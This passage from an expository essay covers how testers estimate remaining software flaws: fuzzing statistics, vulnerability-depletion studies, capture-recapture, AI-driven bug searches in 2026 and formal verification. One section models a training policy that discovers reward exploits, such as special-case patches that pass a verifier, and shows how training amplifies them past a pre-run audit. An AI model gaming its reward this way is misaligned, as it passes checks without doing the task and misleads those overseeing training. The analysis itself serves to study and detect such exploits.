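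The discovery probability is the chance that the next test does something new, whether running new code or triggering a new bug. Since triggering an unseen bug counts as doing something new, the chance of triggering one cannot exceed the discovery probability. The coverage rate is the average number of new things per test. Each test that does something new adds at least one to the total, so the average is at least as large as the share of tests that do something new.

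The first inequality is true by definition, but in practice the tester estimates the discovery probability from code coverage alone. That estimate can miss a bug in code the tests have already run, as happened with NSS. If a fuzzer had stopped finding new code in NSS, the estimate would have been low however likely the flaw was to be triggered.

A program with a low residual risk can still have flaws. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that a fuzzing campaign that finds no vulnerabilities, however long it runs, gives no confidence that none exist. The Good-Turing estimate is compatible with this because it concerns the chance that the next input will reveal a flaw. A flaw that one random input in 10^15 would trigger adds almost nothing to that chance.

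### Counting runs instead of pieces of code

An Enigma message used one sequence, but a single run of a program can execute thousands of pieces of code. Dividing singletons by tests then estimates the coverage rate, which can be far above the discovery probability. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program with a long, rarely visited branch. After 99 runs there are four singletons, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters the long branch and raises the number of singletons to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 10.21, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

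Their remedy, which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, is to count runs instead:

discovery probability ≈ (runs that contain at least one singleton) / n

In the example, the hundredth run raises the count from two to three, so the estimate is 0.03. The formula comes from Ma and Chao, who devised it for data such as Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to occur together. Lee and Böhme found a way to update the count without storing a record of every run, which makes the formula practical for fuzzers that run thousands of tests a second.

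They tried it on eight widely used programs from FuzzBench, a standard collection for comparing fuzzers. They switched off the fuzzer's feedback so that every input came from the same distribution, and ran 20 campaigns of 24 hours each on every program. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they ran the same number of tests again and counted how many reached new code. The table gives averages over the campaigns, per million tests.

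| Program | True discovery probability | Error of Good-Turing | Error of the new estimate | New error as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 101 | 1,020 | 17 | 2% |
| Freetype2 | 54 | 145 | 9.4 | 7% |
| Libxml2 | 295 | 413 | 31 | 8% |
| Libjpeg | 2.3 | 5.6 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Zlib | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Libpcap | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 35% |
| Jsoncpp | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 71% |
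| Libpng | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 95% |

The new estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's, though the gain ranged from fiftyfold for Sqlite3 to almost nothing for Libpng. The improvement matters most to someone deciding when to stop testing. Sqlite3's true discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes, while Good-Turing's took almost six hours.

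Lee and Böhme also checked the estimates against real bugs in four programs. The new estimate was still too high, by a factor of roughly 40 to 350 on average, compared with 120 to 3,600 for Good-Turing. Overestimating is the safer error, and the result suggests that bugs hidden in familiar code did not invalidate the bound in these programs. But the experiment could count only bugs that fuzzing found during the campaign, so it could not have detected a flaw like the one in NSS.

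### What the next discovery costs

Fuzzing finds many bugs. From December 2016, Google ran its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines, and by 2020 they had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*). Yet the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux did not visibly shorten.

Böhme and Falk studied how many more bugs fuzzers would find with more computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so an event after 64 minutes on one machine counted as an event after one minute on 64. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so it understates the computing power needed.

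With 512 machines, the fuzzers would have found in under a minute the same crashes that one machine found in nearly six hours. But finding new bugs in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional discovery. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the number of vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

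A simplified case shows why. Suppose a program has one bug that a random input triggers with probability one in a thousand, another with probability one in ten thousand, a third with probability one in a hundred thousand, and so on. Each bug then takes about ten times as many tests to find as the one before. If the bugs are more closely spaced, so that a hundredfold increase in machines finds five more, the next five will still need another hundredfold increase.

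This partly supports the statistical view. Once a defender has fuzzed a program heavily and fixed the flaws that turned up, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer with twice the budget will probably find few more. But the result depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer, and Ormandy found the NSS flaw with a new one.

Because new discoveries eventually take so much testing, testers would like a rule for when to stop. One proposal is to wait until no more pieces of code have been covered exactly once than exactly twice, and then to estimate how much code the fuzzer can reach in total. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, sets out a plan for testing this rule. The paper, published at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is a registered report, in which researchers commit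 to a method before they collect the data, and it contains no results.

The theory behind the rule is simplest when all pieces are equally easy to reach. If there are 1,000 such pieces and each input covers one, the number of pieces seen exactly once (singletons) equals the number seen exactly twice after about 2,000 inputs. Each count is then about 271, and about 135 pieces have not been seen. From that point on, the number of singletons is an upper bound on the number of unseen pieces. But if the program also has 500 pieces that are almost impossible to reach, the two counts still meet at about 271 while about 635 pieces remain unseen. Attanayake and colleagues accept that such programs can exist. It is still unknown whether they are rare enough for the rule to be useful.

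They plan to run a standard fuzzer with and without its feedback and see whether the two estimates agree once the counts meet. They will also generate ten programs designed so that they know how much code is reachable, and compare the estimates with the truth. They have reason to be cautious, since earlier evaluations found that existing methods tend to underestimate how much code is reachable. Even a good estimate would only be of reachable code, and using it to estimate the remaining bugs requires a further assumption about how many bugs a given amount of code contains.

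### A program that fails on one input

Most of these results assume that the tester keeps drawing inputs in the same way. A small program shows how much this assumption matters. It reads four bytes and crashes only if they match a secret value. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A tester who picks inputs at random needs about that many tries on average.

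Suppose this tester stops after ten million clean tests. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million. The bound is correct, since the true rate is far below it, at about 2.3 in 10 billion.

Now suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct byte leads to a new piece of code. A greybox fuzzer, which records which code each input reaches, keeps any input that gets further than before and makes small changes to it. If it tries all the values of the first byte, then all the values of the second, and so on, it will find the crash in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If it changes a random byte to a random value each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, so finding all four takes about 4,096 tries on average. Random testing would take about a million times as many.

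The random tester's bound was correct for random testing but doesn't apply to this fuzzer. A bound based on the fuzzer's own clean tests would also be misleading, because the chance of triggering the crash rises as the search progresses. At the start, the chance that the next input triggers the crash is essentially zero, because one small change can't correct four bytes. After three correct bytes, it is 1 in 1,024. The early tests were clean because the search had not got far enough.

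Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk once a fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who trusts those estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Guidance helps only if the fuzzer can detect partial progress. If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, the fuzzer would get no signal from one, two or three correct bytes and would do no better than random guessing.

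### 100,000 clean rollouts

A policy in training also learns from its results. A developer might audit a set of environments by collecting 100,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) from the policy before training. If reviewers check every rollout and find no exploits, then by the rule of three, the rate of exploits is at most 3 in 100,000.

Now the developer trains on 25,088 rollouts per step, the batch size used for Xiaomi's language model MiMo-V2.6. Thirty steps take 752,640 rollouts. If the rate is at the bound and stays there, the expected number of exploits is

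752,640 × 3/100,000 ≈ 23

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the audit can't rule out a rate that high. At the bound, the policy would have a 53% chance of hitting an exploit in the first batch.

A larger audit could tighten the bound, but to be 95% confident that the chance of any exploit during the run is at most 5%, the developer would need about 44 million clean rollouts, 58 times as many as the training run uses. This ratio is the same for a run of any length. The bound also applies only to the mixture of environments as a whole. If the 100,000 rollouts are split equally among 1,000 environments, each environment has only 100 clean rollouts, and its own bound is 3%.

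All this assumes a fixed rate, but training is meant to change what the policy does. When one attempt in a group of eight earns the reward through an exploit and the other seven fail, the group's average reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is then about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each success when two attempts pass. Training therefore reinforces an exploit especially strongly on a hard task, where nothing else has worked.

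Suppose, for illustration, that each step multiplies the odds of using the exploit by 1.5. Starting from 3 in 100,000, the rate reaches 0.17% after ten steps, 9% after 20 and 85% after 30. A batch at that point would contain about 21,000 uses of the exploit, where the fixed-rate calculation predicts fewer than one. The audit's bound was correct on the day of the audit, but it stopped holding because its derivation assumes a constant p, and the training algorithm raises p whenever the policy finds the exploit. Butler and Finelli warned that a changing failure rate makes the statistical problem harder, because the tester must then estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

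Rarity still offers some protection. If the policy uses an exploit once in a billion rollouts, a run of 752,640 rollouts has less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting it. Training can't reinforce an exploit that never happens. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for getting halfway to an exploit, like the program that compares all four bytes at once. But the rate can rise before the first hit. A policy that learns to write special-case patches on one task may start trying them on others, and a verifier that gives partial credit could reward the steps leading up to an exploit.

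### Estimating again as the policy changes

Defenders of the statistical approach can reply that these examples misuse it. The method requires tests drawn from the distribution that will apply in use, and samples from an untrained policy don't come from the distribution a trained policy will produce. The remedy is to sample the policy as it changes and keep revising the estimate.

Estimates of the remaining risk in greybox fuzzing can be corrected for adaptive bias, but they are imprecise. Böhme and colleagues introduced two kinds of estimator that make this correction, and Lee and Böhme later tested versions of both on eight programs. One uses only data collected since the fuzzer last found something new. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600, which could lead an engineer to stop testing far too early. The other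 makes a separate estimate for each input that the fuzzer might modify next and averages them. Lee and Böhme's improved version of it was typically too high by a factor of about 33. Overestimating the risk is safer, but a developer who relies on this estimator may keep testing long after the risk has become acceptable.

One advantage of training is that every batch is already a sample from the current policy. In the example where the odds grow by half at every step, suppose reviewers inspect 300 random rollouts from each batch. They have a 97% chance of catching the exploit within the first 13 batches, after 3,900 inspections. By then the policy has used the exploit about 290 times, and the rate is still only about 0.4%. Reviewers inspect far fewer rollouts this way than the 44 million in the audit, and nobody has to predict what the policy will learn.

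It also comes too late to certify the environment in advance, since the policy has already been rewarded for those 290 exploits. The 97% figure holds only if reviewers recognise every exploit they see. If they recognise only one in ten, their chance of catching one by the same point falls to about 29%.

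## The view that flaws can be searched out until few are left

Many people who work in security would rather remove a program's flaws than estimate, as statisticians do, how often the remaining ones will show up. A program that nobody changes is a finite text, so it has a finite number of flaws. Fixing a flaw removes it for good, provided the fix doesn't add another. A long enough search should therefore leave few flaws, and perhaps none.

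Whether searching for flaws helps in practice depends on how many there are to begin with. If a program has ten and a year of searching finds five, another year or two could find nearly all the rest. If it has 10,000, a century of searching at the same rate would find only 500.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers ask whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. The question came up in a debate about whether the US National Security Agency should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the choice depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, every fix removes a flaw that someone else could have used. If they are dense, the Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different flaws, and fixing the ones the Americans find does little about the ones the Chinese find.

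Geer (2015) points out in *The Undiscovered* that fixing one flaw out of six is a large improvement, while fixing one out of 6,000 has no detectable value. Geer leaned toward thinking that flaws are sparse. He had recommended that the US government buy up the vulnerabilities on the market and have them all fixed, which makes sense only if there aren't too many to buy.

Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others. A flaw that one person has just found is probably one of the easier ones, so someone else is likely to find it soon. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers discovered it independently within two days of each other. Fixing such flaws can make a program much safer even if thousands of harder ones remain.

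Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gives a third answer, which is that intensive research can make flaws rare in a particular project, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but there is an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep adding more. On this view, searching works wherever people do enough of it, but most software never gets that much attention.

### Two attempts to measure depletion

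If search is using up a fixed stock of flaws, new finds should become rarer. In the simplest model, a program starts with N flaws and searchers find each one at the same constant rate b. The expected number of finds per year at time t is then

N × b × e^(−bt)

If 100 flaws have a half-life of two and a half years, searchers find about 24 in the first year and only six in the sixth.

*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper by Rescorla, was the first serious attempt to find this pattern. Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to follow four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None had a significant decline in vulnerabilities found per quarter, and the fitted line for Windows NT sloped slightly upward. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in released software, from 1997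 to 2000. The rate of finds declined significantly only for the 1999 group.

When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, the number discovered did fall with age, with a half-life of about two and a half years. But he thought this overstated the true depletion. His data ended around 2002, and a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw, so old flaws were bound to look rare.

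He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and that the benefits of finding and publishing flaws were therefore doubtful. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix. That harm is justified only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, which is unlikely if there are very many flaws to find.

However, Rescorla's failure to find a decline is weak evidence that there was none. FreeBSD 4.0 had 39 reported flaws over about 12 quarters. The best-fitting line falls by 0.31 flaws per quarter, which would be a steep decline, from about five a quarter to about one and a half. With so few flaws, the data are compatible with either that decline or none.

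Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. If even OpenBSD didn't improve, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one by hand through old versions of the code. This dated flaws more reliably than Rescorla's index, which often omitted older versions that had the same problem.

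Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first release studied. Only these bear on the question, because they come from a fixed stock. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of how reliability grows. Only one both fitted the data and predicted each next report acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

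Progress was slow, though, and half of the reported original flaws took more than two and a half years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted faster depletion from a smaller data set. The 27-year-old crash flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026 dates from around the start of the OpenBSD study and went undiscovered for two decades after the study ended.

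### Fewer flaws or less searching?

Both studies counted reports but could not measure how hard people were looking. Reports will fall if flaws become scarce, but also if researchers lose interest in a program. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that where discoveries do decline, the cause may be a drop in effort.

A method from wildlife biology makes it possible to see how much this could matter. Geer describes a biologist who catches frogs for a fixed time, removes them from the pond, and later hunts again for equally long. If the first hunt catches n₁ frogs and the second n₂, the drop reveals what fraction of the population the first hunt removed. The number of frogs at the start was about

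N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Catches of 78 and 57 frogs give a population of about 290. Geer suggests reading the OpenBSD study the same way. Its catches of 58 and 28 flaws give 112 at the start, of which 26 would have remained at the end.

The formula assumes that both hunts were equally thorough. Suppose instead that people searched less in the second half, and that the number of flaws they found was proportional to their effort as well as to the remaining stock. The same two counts then lead to very different estimates:

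| Effort in the second half, compared with the first | Flaws at the start | Flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 112 | 26 |
| 80% | 146 | 60 |
| 60% | 297 | 211 |
| 50% | about 1,700 | about 1,600 |

If effort fell by half, searching had removed very few of the flaws, and reports fell almost entirely because people searched less. Effort may instead have grown, in which case OpenBSD had fewer flaws left than the first row suggests. Rescorla thought the overall level of bug finding had been fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but he had to judge this from the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain.

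Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related program. If flaws were running out, fixes should have become rarer, but Neuhaus and Plattner found no evidence that they had. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them, as one would expect if fixes were limited by a shortage of labour rather than of flaws.

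Ozment later pointed out in his doctoral dissertation that discovery models assume each find is independent of the others, but someone who discovers a new kind of mistake often looks for it elsewhere and reports several cases at once. When he tested the OpenBSD data, some finds depended on others even after he had merged the obviously related ones, so he chose not to fit a discovery model. This casts doubt on the 67.6% estimate, though the drop from 58 reports to 28 doesn't rely on any model.

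### Old code and new code

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD and 1,630 for Firefox. They then calculated the residual vulnerability density, which is the number of flaws present in the code on a given date that developers fixed only later, divided by lines of code. It averaged about 4 per million lines for OpenBSD and 46 for Firefox, and generally fell over time in both.

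Part of this fall comes from the method, which, like the lifetime data, leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. The gap is largest for recent years. Suppose the true number of flaws never changes and each lasts four years on average. The method would count 92% of the flaws present ten years before the end of the data, but only 39% of those present two years before the end and 22% of those present one year before. The curve would fall steeply even though the number of flaws stayed the same. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for recent releases may be too low. The effect can't easily explain a decline in OpenBSD's first decade, though, so the early part of its curve is better evidence than the end.

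They also measured the density of flaws in the code that each release added. The density fluctuated without a clear trend, and they concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In one OpenBSD release, the overall density rose, partly because the new code contained nine vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. Of their 140 flaws, 53 were introduced after the first release, and the code added in the next release had almost four times as many reported flaws per line as the original code.

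For software that keeps changing, searching can therefore lower the number of flaws but can't bring it to zero. If programmers add *a* flaws a year and each survives for *m* years on average, the number present at any time settles at

S = a × m

If a program gains ten new flaws a year and each flaw lasts four years, it will usually contain about 40. Searchers who work twice as fast can cut this to 20, but the number climbs again if they stop.

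This may be why studies of larger software collections are less encouraging. In *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues studied Debian, a Linux distribution that packages a huge amount of open-source software. They found no clear evidence that the rate of new vulnerabilities in widely used programs falls over time. This was true even of Debian's "stable" releases, where new code should be a smaller problem, so new code can't be the whole explanation. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that any modern software in use always has undiscovered vulnerabilities.

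### Do separate searchers find the same flaws?

Trends in flaw discovery take years to measure and depend on how much effort people put into searching. A more direct test of how many flaws a program has is the overlap between what different searchers find. If a program has 20 equally findable flaws and two people each find ten, they should have about five in common, but if it has 1,000, they will probably have none.

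The best-known measurement comes from RAND, an American research organisation that obtained a rare collection of more than 200 privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) and their exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of these that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. According to CyberScoop, the study found a rate of 5.7% a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the average life expectancy of an exploit as 6.9 years. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

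Taken at face value, these figures support the view that flaws are dense. Many people were searching widely used software, yet in a typical year they found only about one in 18 of the flaws this one group had found.

Boeck, who writes about IT security, considers the data too weak for such conclusions. All 207 vulnerabilities came from one unnamed company that sells exploits and has an interest in showing that secret flaws stay secret. RAND removed another 20 to 30 because they were operationally sensitive, without explaining how it chose them. Boeck's main objection concerns the 5.7%. The debate was about how often a rival government or criminal group finds the same flaw, but RAND had no data on such groups and measured overlap with public disclosures instead. Its researchers called this substitution a weak assumption. Lawfare also notes the mismatch, but adds that the substitute might overstate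 the risk.

Another study from the same year, by Trey Herr and Schneier, found a higher figure. It examined more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile operating systems and other software. According to Blaze's summary, between 15% and 22% of them had also been found by at least one other person or group. Blaze calls the evidence so far unsatisfying and somewhat contradictory.

The two results may both be right about different flaws. Easy flaws tend to attract several reports and are soon fixed, so they don't stay in a private collection for long. The flaws that remain in the collection are mostly ones that outsiders have trouble finding. A low collision rate among them shows that hard flaws are rarely rediscovered, but it is weak evidence of how many easy ones are left.

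### Estimating what two searchers both missed

Overlap can also be turned into an estimate of the total. Biologists call the method capture-recapture. In Geer's example, someone catches 41 frogs, marks them and puts them back. A week later they catch 62 frogs, of which six have marks. If 41 marked frogs make up the same share of the pond as six do of the second catch, then

N = (41 × 62) / 6 ≈ 424

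A standard correction for small samples lowers this to 377.

For software, the two catches are the lists of flaws that two independent auditors find. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first auditor found a third of the flaws that the second found, so presumably also about a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Together the auditors have found 30 different flaws, and they should expect that both missed about 30 more.

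The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose that a program really has 100 flaws, 50 of them easy and 50 hard. Each auditor finds an easy flaw with a probability of 60% and a hard one with a probability of 2%. The expected results are:

- Each auditor finds 31 flaws, 30 of them easy.
- The two lists share 18 flaws, practically all of them easy.
- The estimated total is 31 × 31 / 18, or about 53.

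The auditors have found 44 different flaws. Another 56 are left, including nearly all the hard ones, but the auditors conclude that only about nine are left. The large overlap shows that they have found almost all the easy flaws, but the formula uses it to estimate the total number of flaws, easy and hard.

The error always goes in this direction when the two auditors find the same things easy. If p is the chance that an auditor finds a particular flaw, the formula gives roughly

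N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only if every flaw has the same p. The estimate can therefore exceed the true number only by chance.

Auditors with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one mostly examines network code and the other how the program reads files, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a large total even for a fairly clean program. A low collision rate could likewise mean that flaws are dense or that the searchers work differently.

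Geer cites a partial remedy from Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied design reviews in 1993. They recommended sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. This works only if more than one reviewer finds some of the flaws in each group. In the example above, two auditors have about a 2% chance of both finding even one of the same hard flaws, so they would almost certainly have nothing to estimate from. Geer also proposes that at least three independent teams attack the same target. He knew of nobody who had applied these methods to undiscovered vulnerabilities.

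### Why new searchers matter

Bug bounties bring in many searchers with different habits. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) found that the issues outsiders report differ significantly from those a company's own staff find. Outsiders therefore find issues that the same staff might miss even with more time. The study also found that the chance of someone else rediscovering a vulnerability is not negligible. Many vulnerabilities are easy to find, so it is worth finding and fixing them.

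An individual searcher usually finds flaws more slowly over time, for the same reason that fuzzers need ever more machines to find another bug. Suppose that a bounty hunter finds one flaw in the first week and that the total time spent doubles with each further find. The hunter will have five flaws after 16 weeks and will need another 16 weeks to find the sixth. If 16 hunters spend one week each instead, they will report 16 flaws. Even if half of these are duplicates, the company learns of eight flaws, rather than five, from the same 16 weeks of work.

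A drop in the number of flaws each person finds is therefore poor evidence that a program has few left. The searchers may only have used up their own ideas. Similarly, Ormandy found the NSS flaw only when he tried a new fuzzer.

Firefox has a bounty program, and Shi and colleagues think it helps explain why the browser's density of flaws started high but fell faster than OpenBSD's. Over each project's first nine years, a vulnerability lasted 549 days on average in Firefox and 1,227 in OpenBSD. But Firefox also has many more developers and users, and it publishes test versions before each release, so the difference can't all be attributed to the bounty.

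*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* also finds that the vulnerabilities attackers use differ significantly from those that staff or outsiders report. If defenders and attackers look in different places, defenders can fix most of the flaws they are able to find and still leave attackers with nearly as many to use. The study suggests redirecting the search toward the kinds of flaws that attackers use.

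### The AI searches of 2026

AI models made it much easier to search for software flaws in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave early access to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of widely used software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools.

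The wider public record also gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. A rise this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier searches had left few flaws, at least across software as a whole.

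Mozilla argues that defenders can now catch up. They were behind, according to an argument by Ross Anderson that Rescorla summarises, because an attacker needs only one flaw but a defender has to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 hard flaws and an attacker has a one in a thousand chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A defender who searches ten times as hard will fix about ten flaws, which barely changes the attacker's chance.

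To bring that chance down to 1%, the defender has to remove about 990 of the 1,000 flaws, which takes roughly 4,600 times the attacker's effort. No company could hire enough people for that, but a large company might be able to run a model that many times, especially if it gets the model first and can search the code before release. In this respect Mozilla's optimism is reasonable. Easier search helps both sides, but only the defender can permanently remove the flaws it finds.

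Fixing flaws is also where defenders are furthest behind. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the rest may be recent, but an unfixed flaw is still in the program even if the maintainer knows about it. Clubic's report also says that attackers still exploit close to 1.4% of vulnerabilities. If the total doubled and that share held steady, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

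The number of real flaws among the reports is less clear. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, outside experts reviewed 198 of the Mythos findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is a good result for those findings, but it doesn't establish the overall rate of false alarms, each of which takes up a maintainer's time. Researchers who tested similar models found that a model that catches nearly every real bug may also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that programmers have already fixed.

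Schneier and Lie also expect these models to do best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular web frameworks. The models will probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Mozilla's argument is therefore most convincing for programs like Firefox, which resemble the training code and have a large staff to fix the flaws the models find.

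Even there, the argument holds only if repeated searches of the same code find fewer and fewer new flaws. The totals for 2026 don't show whether this happens, because they combine first searches of neglected programs with later searches of well-studied ones, and results from several generations of models. A useful test would run one model repeatedly over one frozen version of a program, count the new confirmed flaws from each pass, and then do the same with a different model.

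The results so far suggest that changing the model would matter a great deal. Mythos took over the ten programs that had withstood earlier models. It also turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two. If repeated searches with one model stop finding flaws, it is reasonable to believe that an attacker using the same model will find little more. But the next model may start finding flaws again at the rate of a first search.

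## The view that exploits must be excluded by design and proof

A defender who relies on searching has to start again whenever a stronger searcher appears. Specialists in formal verification would rather build a program so that certain flaws can't occur, and then prove that they don't. Such a proof covers every input at once, including those nobody thought to try, so it holds against future attackers as well as present ones. (Dijkstra's dictum about testing was part of an argument for working this way.)

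### A kernel with a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is deliberately tiny, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and ordinary programs handle jobs such as storing files. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel.

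Functional correctness means that the code does only what its specification allows:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The specification is a precise mathematical description of what each kernel operation does. If its assumptions hold, the proof also implies that the kernel never crashes, never loops forever and can't be subverted by malformed requests.

Programs can send a kernel endlessly many sequences of requests, so nobody could check them all. The proof relies mainly on invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. If this is true when the kernel starts, and every operation keeps it true, then it is true after any sequence of operations. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, with a computer checking each step.

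They had to assume the correctness of the hardware, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the kernel's management of caches (small, fast copies of memory) and the compiler, which translates C into machine code. For some versions, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because a separate tool proves that the machine code matches what the main proof assumes about the C code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

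Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 11, plus about nine more for general tools and research. Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and proving that code correct revealed another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or created security vulnerabilities.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. In July 2026 the foundation fixed a critical flaw that let a program with enough control over memory crash the whole system. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that the flaw also affected verified versions because it was in the handling of caches, which the proof assumes is correct. The proof was still valid,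 but for 17 years it had not ruled out crashes.

A later release of seL4 followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues. Even with a kernel as thoroughly proved as seL4, developers have to search the unproved parts for flaws.

### Languages that rule out one kind of flaw

Few programs have a proof like this. Heiser estimates that the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about 100 times the work. It takes less work to rule out one kind of flaw everywhere.

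Many serious vulnerabilities, including the NSS flaw, are memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory it has already freed. In C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects code that might use memory after freeing it, and the running program stops before going past the end of a buffer. An overlong signature could still have crashed a version of NSS written in such a language, but it couldn't have overwritten the addresses of functions.

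Google has moved much of Android's new code to memory-safe languages. Its security team reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did not have to rewrite the old code, because developers added fewer new memory errors each year and the total fell as people found and fixed the old ones.

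Rust's guarantee covers only memory errors. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", where they have to prevent those errors themselves. A verifier written entirely in safe Rust could still give full reward to the special-case patch in the Django environment, because that patch involves no memory error.

### Where proofs stopped

If proofs work as advertised, bugs in verified software should turn up only outside the proved part. Researchers have checked this several times.

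In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert, much of which had been proved correct. Six of the CompCert bugs silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the unverified part that first processes the C program. Two more arose because the specification didn't limit the size of a number in one processor's instructions. They also found a handful of crashes. In every other compiler, they found bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges code to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stage, which had been proved correct, after using six years of processor time.

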